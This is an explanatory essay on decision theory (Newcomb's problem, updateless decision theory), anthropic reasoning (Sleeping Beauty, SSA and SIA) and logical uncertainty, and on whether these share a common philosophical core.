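# Decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty: do their links show a common philosophical core?

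## Three problems about choice and belief, and the claim that they share a core

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. Probability theory covers how sure the agent should be. The two work well together for most purposes, but three kinds of problem give them trouble. The first is how to choose when somebody can predict what you will do, or when a copy of you faces the same choice elsewhere. The second is what to believe about which observer you are when several people, or one person at several times, have exactly the same evidence. The third is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts you have not worked out.

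Statisticians and philosophers at first studied these three problems separately. Since then, a fairly small group of researchers has found links between them. Some, especially the cryptographer and writer Wei Dai, have concluded that all three draw on one general capacity for philosophy, and that people ought to study this capacity directly. That conclusion combines several claims, which are easier to separate once the problems have been described.

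### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example of choice under prediction, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) made it famous in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asked readers to imagine a being they trust enormously to predict their choices. As far as they know, it has never been wrong about them, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation they now face.

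You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. You know that the being has already predicted your choice. You also know that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

| | Being foresaw one box | Being foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
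| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Two theories of rational choice correspond to these two lines of thought. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in print in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, developing an idea that Robert Stalnaker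 had put in a letter to David Lewis. Both theories multiply the payoff in each possible state of the world by a probability and add up the results. They differ over which probability to use:

- EDT uses P(state | act), the probability of the state given that you do the act.
- CDT uses the probability that the state would hold if you were to do the act, which counts only what the act can bring about.

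Suppose the being is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, as they would for any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the being's accuracy doesn't affect the choice, because your act cannot change a prediction already made. There is some fixed probability q that the million is there, whatever you do. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

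The usual complaint against CDT is that its followers end up poorer. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it matters. They say that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that someone who takes one box and finds a million could have had another thousand by taking both. Some concede that it may be rational to turn yourself beforehand into the sort of person who takes one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. On that view, the best disposition to have differs from the best act to perform, and much later work starts from this difference.

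The same problem can arise without a supernatural predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) showed this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with two identical deterministic programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. CDT holds p fixed, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 2. Neither program causes the other's move, but they are the same program given the same input, so it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. CDT does not account for this kind of constraint.

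EDT has its own problem cases, and Soares and Fallenstein devised one of them too. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming, and sends a demand for $100 million if (a) there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or (b) there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains the whole scheme in the demand. An agent following EDT reasons that paying would be excellent news, since it would mean there is no scandal, so it pays, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one. Over both possibilities, an agent that pays such demands can expect to lose about $100 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

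Both theories therefore fail in some cases if the test of a decision theory is how well its followers do. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is the right test.

### Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating belief is belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. A person could know every fact about the world and still not know these things. David Lewis gave an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

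Elga (2000) made this a problem about probability with a puzzle in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you wake up, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

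You could answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and you knew all along that you would wake at least once, so you have learned nothing new. Elga argued for 1/3. On waking, you could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If someone told you that the coin had landed tails, you would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally likely. Now suppose someone told you only that it was Monday. The researchers wake you on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it afterwards. You would then be judging a fair coin that had not yet been tossed, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. This makes all three situations equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/3.

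Each answer has an awkward consequence. Someone who answers one half has to divide the probability of tails equally between the two days, giving each a quarter. On learning that it is Monday, that person's confidence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Someone who answers one third goes to sleep with confidence 1/2 in heads, certain that it will be 1/3 on waking, without any new information about the world or any lapse of reasoning. Elga accepted this consequence and concluded that a perfectly rational person's confidence can change in this way, because the question of what day it is has become relevant to the question about the coin.

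The two numbers come from two general principles of anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from one's own existence or position as an observer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason within each possible world as if you were drawn at random from a chosen class of observers. In a simple example from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, and each prisoner should be 90% sure of being in a blue cell. Hardly anyone objects to that answer, but the number of observers in that example is known, while in Sleeping Beauty it depends on the coin. SSA leaves the two possible worlds at their original odds and applies the random draw only within each, which gives 1/2 for heads.

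Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. If each waking counts as an observer, heads has one and tails has two, so the weights are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, and heads gets a probability of 1/3. Armstrong (2011) works through both calculations in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* and notes that Bostrom used the name SIA for something narrower.

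SSA usually gives 1/2, but the answer depends on who is in the reference class. If the class contains only Beauty's own wakings, the answer is 1/2. If it also contains 98 bystanders, and each waking counts as a separate observer, Beauty is one of 99 observers under heads and two of 100 under tails. Finding yourself to be Beauty is then evidence for tails, and the probability of heads drops to about 0.336. Bostrom left the choice of class open when he stated the principle, and called it a crucial issue.

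The standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence doesn't help much here, because under it a person who becomes certain of something stays certain. That works for permanent facts, such as the atomic number of lead, but a sensible person who is certain at 11:30 that "it is not yet noon" gives up that belief half an hour later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is general agreement that the rule needs amending or supplementing for self-locating beliefs, and several rival amendments have been proposed.

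### A digit of pi

In June 2026 the record calculation of pi stood at 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days to compute, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The quadrillionth decimal digit is well past that point, so the calculation leaves open whether it is a 7.

The definition of pi fixes the answer, and you need only more calculation to find it, not more information about the physical world. Still, one chance in ten seems right for now. If you learned that the digit was odd, you would presumably move to one chance in five. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about statements that logic or mathematics already settles but that you have not worked out.

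The laws of probability forbid the answer "one in ten". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the argument for the 87,653rd digit. By law, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. Suppose instead that the digit is not a 7. Then "the digit is not a 7" is a theorem and has probability 1 by the same argument, which leaves 0 for the 7. The only permitted values are therefore 0 and 1, and you cannot tell which applies without calculating the digit.

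Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that any assignment of probabilities that respects logic gives probability 1 to everything provable in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are strong enough to prove the output of any program that eventually stops, so an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability is already certain what every such program will print.

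We can think of probability as a way of dividing belief among the ways the world might be. A coin lands heads in some possible worlds and tails in others, but the quadrillionth digit of pi is the same in all of them, so belief about that digit can't be divided this way.

Even if the theory describes an ideal that real people should get as close to as they can, it is not obvious what getting close would mean. The classic defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. With mathematical facts, a bookmaker can set such a trap by knowing one fact that you don't, so the only complete protection is to know all of logic. The statistician L. J. Savage complained that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the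 prize. Replying to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking called the difficulty "entirely general". *Logical Induction* (2016) traces it back further, at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

One fix is to drop the offending law for any implication that nobody has proved yet. This permits "one in ten", but as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues observe, it doesn't determine what the probability should be before a proof is found. One in ten is an obvious choice for a remote digit of pi, because there are ten candidates and no known reason to favour any of them. Most mathematical statements offer no such guide. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) further argues that nothing is random about whether a proof exists, that distinct propositions are not repeated trials of one experiment, and that mathematicians mostly don't put numbers on their doubts. It is fair to ask what "a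 60% chance" of a theorem means. The most developed answer so far is logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit.

### Four readings of the claim

These problems share a family resemblance, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) offers an explanation: standard theories treat the agent as outside its environment and large enough to hold a full model of it, while a real agent is part of the world, smaller than the rest of it, made of the same stuff and open to copying. The paper places predictors and copies under decision theory, and both anthropics and logical uncertainty under the building of world-models. It treats all of these as subproblems of one concept, along with others unrelated to the three examples above, such as how to build a successor you can trust.

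That is a view about subject matter. Dai's is at least partly a view about the people doing the work. In Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, the route runs from puzzles about copying and forgetting, to decision theory, to the question of where decision theory itself comes from. Since it comes from philosophers doing philosophy, Dai ends at metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. A person could agree with Demski and Garrabrant and see no reason to follow Dai there. "They share a core" can in fact mean any of four things:

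1. One theory would answer all three problems.
2. Each problem needs results from the others.
3. People solve all three with one general capacity.
4. That capacity should be studied directly, instead of problem by problem.

The natural candidate for a single theory of all three problems is updateless decision theory, Dai's 2009 proposal to choose by one's prior over all the worlds in which one's decision procedure runs, without first conditioning on one's observations. But even if some such theory answered all three problems, it would not follow that solving one requires solving the others. Newtonian mechanics covers both pendulums and cannonballs, yet one can work out where a cannonball will land without first solving the pendulum.

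Belief and choice depend on each other at least to some extent, because work on each needs results from the other. Armstrong points out that even after Beauty has settled on SSA or SIA, she cannot tell how to act until she knows whether to take account of the matching choice she will make at her other waking, and CDT and EDT differ on that. But this kind of dependence does not imply that the two problems call for a common skill. Biochemists rely on crystallographers for the shapes of proteins, and crystallographers rely on biochemists for samples pure enough to crystallise, yet the two jobs take different training and, very likely, different talents.

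The one-capacity reading concerns a human capacity, philosophical competence, which is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions, including new ones. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai 2010) contrasts people with an imaginary machine that maximises expected utility under a fixed prior. People came to suspect that this whole scheme was wrong or incomplete, which the machine could never do. Even if a single ability lies behind that suspicion, studying it might be a poor way to make progress. Mathematicians presumably use much the same ability in number theory and geometry, but they advance both subjects by proving theorems and hardly ever by studying mathematical ability.

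So the call for direct study is a further claim, about where effort should go. Dai's case for it in 2010 started from the practical worry that building a safe AI seemed to require either solving most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or solving metaphilosophy. Dai thought solving metaphilosophy was "slightly easier". A commenter on the 2023 essay objected that metaphilosophy is so broad a concept that anyone reaches it by thinking hard enough about anything.

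The four readings make different claims, so different evidence bears on each. If a single rule handles Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and a bet on a digit of pi, that supports the reading that one theory covers all three. Theorems that pair SSA or SIA with a particular decision theory also bear on that reading. They bear on mutual need as well, since they show how far an answer about belief constrains an answer about choice. Neither kind of result comes from observing how people reason, so neither can show that people use one capacity.

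The claim that the problems need each other can be tested more directly. We can ask whether updateless choice is possible without probabilities for mathematical facts, and whether progress on logical uncertainty has advanced the other two problems. For the one-capacity reading, the useful evidence is who made the discoveries and whether a person's answer to one puzzle predicts their answers to the rest. Even a strong pattern would be ambiguous, because people who read the same books and argue with the same colleagues tend to agree for that reason alone. The case for studying the capacity directly needs evidence that gives some reason to expect more from that work than from the same effort spent on the problems.

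## Worked puzzles: what choosing a whole policy does to self-locating belief

Dai began thinking about updateless decision theory (UDT) because of puzzles in anthropic reasoning, and the theory turned out to handle problems involving predictors too. Applying it to particular puzzles shows which inputs it needs and what answers it then gives.

### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai considered decisions from the point of view of a computer program. The program has source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. Its decision is an output string, Y.

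Dai asked what follows if S returns one output on X instead of another. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive that output, and its next steps may depend on it. The same is true of a program that runs other code whose answers always match those of S, such as the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, or an accurate predictor. You can also think of the physical universe as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it.

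The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Start with a list of world-programs, P1, P2 and so on, one for each way the universe might be.
2. Give a utility to each possible combination of runs: a history E1 of P1, a history E2 of P2 and so on. If what you want in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, this comes down to a probability for each world and a utility for each run of it.
3. When input X arrives, take each possible output Y in turn, and estimate how likely each combination of runs would be if S returned Y on X.
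4. Multiply these probabilities by the utilities, add up the results, and return the Y with the highest total.

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister writes the total for an output Y as the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all combinations of runs E. U is the utility, and M is the probability in step 3. M comes from a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that Dai left unspecified.

A Bayesian who received X would rule out every world in which X never turns up, then scale up the probabilities of the rest. Here, the weights on the worlds don't change. If nothing in a world depends on what S returns on X, that world adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't affect the choice.

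For this reason the algorithm often behaves as a Bayesian would. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the program gives a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A prediction made after one red ball affects the score only in drawing orders that begin with red. In those orders four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the best prediction is 4/9, the same number that conditioning on the first draw gives.

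The two methods can give different answers when your response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where you observe something else. Newcomb's problem doesn't involve this kind of effect, because its world-program runs S twice on the same input, once when the being makes its prediction and once when you choose. The same output determines both the prediction and your choice, so UDT recommends taking one box.

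### Counterfactual mugging

In Dai's version, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

Paying gets you nothing now. Both CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since each starts from the fact that the coin landed heads. But if Omega had described the arrangement to you early enough, both would have recommended agreeing to pay.

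In Dai's world-program, the agent starts with $100. If Omega's predictions are perfect, an agent that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends up with $100 either way. So UDT recommends paying, even after the agent has seen heads.

Omega doesn't have to be very good at predicting for this to hold. Paying costs $100 half the time, or $50 on average. If paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by d, it brings in 0.5 × d × $10,000, or $5,000d, on average. Paying is therefore better whenever d is more than one percentage point.

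The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes how the other theories' answers depend on timing. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning you and running a simulation. If someone asks you to commit before the scan, CDT recommends committing to pay, because your commitment will affect the simulation. After the scan, CDT recommends refusing, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. EDT recommends committing at any time before you see heads.

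These answers assume that you are sure you are not the simulation. If you give some probability to being the simulated copy, paying might cause Omega to give the real you $10,000, so both CDT and EDT can recommend payment. Here, a belief about which observer you are can lead to the same choice as a rule of choosing by the prior. This holds only if the simulated copy cares what happens to the person outside, and much of what follows also depends on whether copies care about each other.

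A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the best disposition differs from the best act. UDT doesn't allow that distinction, because it defines the right act as whatever the best policy prescribes. It also gives weight to a world the agent knows is not actual. People who find this unacceptable are unlikely to change their minds because of the $5,050.

In 2010 Dai found a fault in the original algorithm, now called UDT1, which chooses one output for one input. The wiki entry illustrates the fault with another coin flip. Someone shows the agent the result and lets it ask for $10 or $20. They also simulate what it would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two requests differ.

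An agent that sees heads has to estimate what it would have done on tails. If it thinks it would have asked for $10 with probability r, whatever it does now, then asking for $10 is worth $10 × r and asking for $20 is worth $20 × (1 − r). When r is above 2/3, it asks for the smaller sum, only because it expects that it would have done the same on tails.

The repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do on each possible observation. Of the four policies here, asking for $20 on both results yields $20, asking for $10 on both yields $10, and the two mixed policies yield nothing. The agent finds the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value before it observes anything, and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it received. In counterfactual mugging the agent has a choice on only one input, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree about it.

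### Sleeping Beauty buys a ticket

Sleeping Beauty fits this framework easily. The world-program runs S once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with the same input each time. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts the idea as "You're all your copies at once", which means that until you learn which day it is, you can act as if it were both days.

Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong works out the most she should pay using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2. Because she can't tell her wakings apart, she will either buy twice or refuse twice if the coin landed tails.

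If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, her expected total gain from buying is ½ × 2(1 − x) from tails plus ½ × (−x) from heads, or 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she treats the two wakings as two people and averages their gains, the expected average is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, or ½ − x, so she should buy at any price below £1/2.

Someone who is two-thirds sure of tails, as SIA implies, would pay up to £2/3 for such a ticket, and someone who is half sure, as SSA implies, would pay up to £1/2. Armstrong gets both answers without either assumption. The two calculations differ only in how Beauty counts gains that go to more than one of her.

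The match extends to a long-standing difficulty with SSA, the choice of reference class, which here becomes a choice of whose welfare to average. With 98 bystanders in the reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of about 0.336. A Beauty who averages everyone's welfare, in a world with 98 other people, spreads two gains of 1 − x over 100 people on tails and one loss of x over 99 on heads. She breaks even at about £0.664, which is exactly the price that someone with a probability of 0.336 for heads would pay.

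You might expect a selfish Beauty to be simpler, but she is harder to pin down. Armstrong uses a variant with no original Beauty. The experimenters create either one person or two, in identical rooms, and we can call them Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, and either is equally likely. On tails both exist. This is how Sleeping Beauty would value the purchase under two definitions of selfishness:

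| | Probability | Cares only about this particular body | Cares about whoever is alone in her position, but not about a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Both agents are selfish, yet they pay different prices. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a reason to do so.

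Some of these results need stronger assumptions than others. In the standard puzzle, the prices for a Beauty who adds or averages depend only on the assumption that she can commit on Sunday to how she will act later. If no earlier Beauty exists to make the commitment, Armstrong has to assume that a problem's history makes no difference to the right decision. The selfish cases need a further principle, that two situations with the same linked choices and the same payoffs call for the same decision. Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle, since it seems to bring in evidential reasoning about what the other copy does.

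Copies are also an unusually easy case because they must choose alike. To cover people who are merely similar, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, their decisions make it true. For two identical players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will both do the same" is self-confirming, but "we will do opposite things" is not, because they would still act alike if they believed it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do likewise, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

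Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at 5p more. The two may then decide differently at prices between £2/3 and about £0.72. They can still correctly assume that they will decide alike at every other price, which is enough for most of the earlier reasoning. When several linkings are possible and the agents prefer different ones, they have to bargain, and ADT has no account of how. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* (2017), Armstrong describes ADT as basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems, with fewer and more natural assumptions.

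### Green rooms and red rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, devised a puzzle in 2009 in which updating seems to lead to a bad bet. A coin toss decides the colors of the rooms in which twenty copies of you wake up. (Yudkowsky used an unknown binary digit of pi instead of a coin, but the calculations are the same.) On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room.

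You should apparently now be 90% sure of heads. The two main theories can agree on this answer. SIA gives it because 18 people could be you on heads and only 2 on tails, and SSA gives it if the reference class contains all twenty copies. You could still answer 50% by limiting the reference class to people in green rooms.

Somebody then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each person in a green room and take $3 from each person in a red room. The deal goes ahead if they all say yes. You care equally about all your copies.

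The deal is worth 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 to the group on heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 on tails. Before you go to sleep, planning to say yes has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. After you wake and see green, saying yes has an expected value of 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

So you would want to refuse before going to sleep and accept on waking, although your values haven't changed and you knew all along that some copies would see green. The reversal doesn't depend on altruism. Yudkowsky repeated the puzzle with an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, and a bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The bet is worth −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after updating. Yudkowsky concluded, with some discomfort, that decision systems will not want their future versions to update on anthropic evidence.

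An agent using UDT avoids the reversal by comparing policies with the original 50% probability for each result. Saying yes on green has an expected value of −$20, so refusing is the better policy both before and after waking.

This may not count against anthropic updating in particular, because one reader pointed out that the puzzle works just as well without copies. In this version, twenty ordinary people share a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red or the reverse, depending on a coin toss. Each draws a marble, and those who draw green vote on the deal. Someone who draws green should be 90% sure that the bucket is mostly green, as in any textbook probability exercise. The calculations are the same, and the group still loses $20 on average if the people with green marbles act on the expected gain of $5.60. Yudkowsky accepted that the two versions were equivalent.

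The 90% belief is sound, and the mistake is in how the voters use it. Heads gets nine times as much weight as tails because nine times as many people see green on heads. But those 18 people share a single deal, and in the calculation each of them counts the full $12 as the result of their own vote. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each voter should take responsibility for only a share of the outcome, 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. A yes vote is then worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2, so the voters refuse.

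If each green-roomer instead has a separate deal, which brings the group $12 on heads or costs it $52 on tails, then 18 deals go through on heads and 2 on tails. The policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = +$56, and an agent that has updated to 90% confidence in heads is right to accept its own deal. The same belief leads to a good choice when each decision has its own payoff, but to a bad one when all the deciders share one payoff and each takes credit for the whole of it. An updating agent can handle both cases, but it needs a rule about shared responsibility as well as a probability. UDT gets the same answers by counting how often each payoff occurs.

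### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher as an argument against SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, T1 and T2, which look about equally plausible. According to T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and according to T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA a theory with a trillion times as many observers is a trillion times as likely to be true.

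Hardly anyone thinks the physicists should listen. Dai turned the case into a decision by adding stakes. The experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, a power plant built on the wrong theory will explode and kill someone.

Under UDT, T1 and T2 keep their original probabilities of one half each. But people are making this decision all over the universe, and there are about a trillion times as many of them if T2 is true. A policy of skipping the experiment saves each of them a dollar in a T2 universe, but leads to a death each time in a T1 universe. For every death in a T1 universe, about a trillion people save a dollar in a T2 universe. An agent that adds up benefits and harms should therefore skip the experiment if it values a life at less than a trillion dollars.

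The philosopher recommended the same choice, but here nobody has to be nearly certain of T2 to make it. The disagreement has moved from physics to a familiar question in ethics, which is whether a tiny benefit to an enormous number of people can outweigh a death. Dai noticed the similarity to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye.

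The odds the philosopher should accept also depend on what he values. In Armstrong's treatment, if he doesn't care about his copies, he should bet on the larger universe at even odds, because winning is worth the same to him in either universe. If he adds up everyone's welfare, he should accept extremely long odds, because in the larger universe an enormous number of copies share each win or loss. Armstrong considers this no stranger than ordinary expected-utility reasoning about huge stakes with small probabilities, though many people find that reasoning strange too. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, even SIA would not make the larger one more probable.

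Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument the same way. That argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because you would be more likely to find yourself this early in human history if few people were still to come. Armstrong replaces the probability with a choice between two coupons that each pay £1 with probability p. One pays if humanity survives, and the other pays if an unrelated event occurs. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the unrelated coupon because it sometimes pays in a world with few people, where £1 raises the average more. The survival coupon pays only in a world with many people. This person appears to bet on doom while giving survival the same probability as everyone else does.

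### Values in place of credences

In each of these cases UDT reaches a decision from the ordinary probabilities of the worlds and a set of values, without needing the probability that you are one copy rather than another. The dispute between 1/2 and 1/3 becomes a difference between people who average value across copies and people who add it up. Dai summed this up by saying that UDT converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical ones.

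A single rule gives an answer in Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and Sleeping Beauty's purchase, which supports the idea that one theory could cover both decision theory and anthropics. But the rule gives no answer about Beauty's purchase until her values are specified, and those values largely determine the answer, as SIA or SSA used to.

Dai saw three ways to respond. People with firm intuitions about what to believe could adjust their morality to fit. People with firm moral intuitions could adjust their beliefs instead. Or one could decide that belief and morality shouldn't depend on each other so closely, which would mean the whole approach is misguided. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two, which led to a proposal to discount the value of individuals by a measure of complexity and to the thought that the choice of a prior might be more or less arbitrary.

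One critic complained that UDT mostly hides the problem instead of solving it. If you went through a long series of experiments that split you into copies, you would remember some frequency of results. The critic thought there must be a fact about what that frequency would be, regardless of what you care about.

Dai answered with a case in which remembered frequency is a poor guide. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies, B and C, of a person labelled A. All three guess whether they are A before they learn their labels. For each one who guesses right, the experimenter makes a further copy, who gets cake. Only A survives to the next round, so the survivor remembers having been A every time. Yet guessing "not A" gets cake for two copies per round, compared with one for guessing "A". The critic replied that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating, and that counting every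 copy who ever learned a label would make the frequency of A one third.

The example shows that a remembered frequency can differ from the odds at which it pays to bet, but not that a person waiting to learn a label has nothing to be right or wrong about. Armstrong comes closer to an argument for that stronger claim, finding that the usual defences of probability don't settle which of the two answers is right. If Beauty says "tails" at every waking through a hundred experiments, she will be right at about 100 of her 150 wakings, but in only about 50 experiments. You have to know whether to count wakings or experiments before you can say which figure measures her accuracy.

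The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, doesn't want to give up the question. Carlsmith accepts using an updateless theory to keep an agent's plans consistent over time, but asks people not to throw out epistemology in the process. Anthropics seems to be about what we can learn from a certain kind of evidence. A selfish person who follows CDT and updates in the ordinary way can still wonder whether the Doomsday argument is sound or whether the universe is infinite, and it doesn't help much to tell that person that the question disappears for altruists who choose by their priors.

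Carlsmith admits he is open to the awkward objection that someone who argues for SIA but always acts updatelessly isn't really using SIA. Carl Shulman compared such a person to a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) similarly argues that SIA, and SSA with the widest possible reference class, can each be justified as rules of belief without relying on any decision theory. On this view, if either rule leads to bad bets when combined with EDT, that is no reason to think the rule false. The green rooms seem to support this, since the voters did badly with a belief of 90%, yet nobody doubts that 90% is correct in the marble version.

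A further difficulty is that most people seem to have indexical values, which they would state using words like "me" or "now". Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries. They state their values in the same words but want opposite things. Copies of a selfish person are in the same position.

Values like these are not very stable under reflection. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai gave an example. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Since you don't know beforehand which copy you will be, you can expect half a unit if the chooser takes the one unit and a whole unit if it gives the other copy two. You would therefore like the chooser to be generous, but a chooser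 as selfish as you are will take the one unit. A selfish person who foresaw this would want to stop being selfish in that way before the copying began.

A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* extends this argument to whole populations. Agents who expect their later selves to act against their present wishes have a reason to become updateless and drop their indexical values, if they can. Most agents in the universe might then descend from agents that did this.

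Dai considered three ways to build a selfish agent:

- It could value its own perceptions. Such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and would want to change itself.
- It could start out caring about everyone, and stop caring about anyone who hasn't seen what it has seen. This agent has the same trouble.
- It could have a detailed description of itself written into its goals from the beginning. This is stable, but people aren't born with such a description in their brains.

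A commenter objected that no description is necessary because an agent can point to itself, much as an address in a computer's memory still refers to the right data after someone moves the computer. That seems right for ordinary life, but it doesn't work when the agent is copied. There are then two machines, and the original address doesn't determine which of them the earlier agent should care about.

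If you found that your values had narrowed as you learned which person you were, you could freeze them as they are now, which would keep you selfish and make you stable. Or you could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to the values you had before you observed anything, which would make you care about everyone equally. An artificial agent of the second design would freeze its values, because that serves its current values best. Dai thought a person might reasonably do either, and didn't know which was right.

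Others are less worried. In a later discussion, one researcher compared a conflict between copies to the one between a person who sets an early alarm and the same person when it rings. Both are disagreements between versions of one agent, and rational agents should be able to settle them by bargaining. But the copies need values to bargain with, and UDT takes those as given. In 2023 Dai still listed as open problems what to do about the indexical values people seem to have and where the preferences that replace anthropic probabilities come from.

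## Theorems: which self-locating probabilities fit which decision theory

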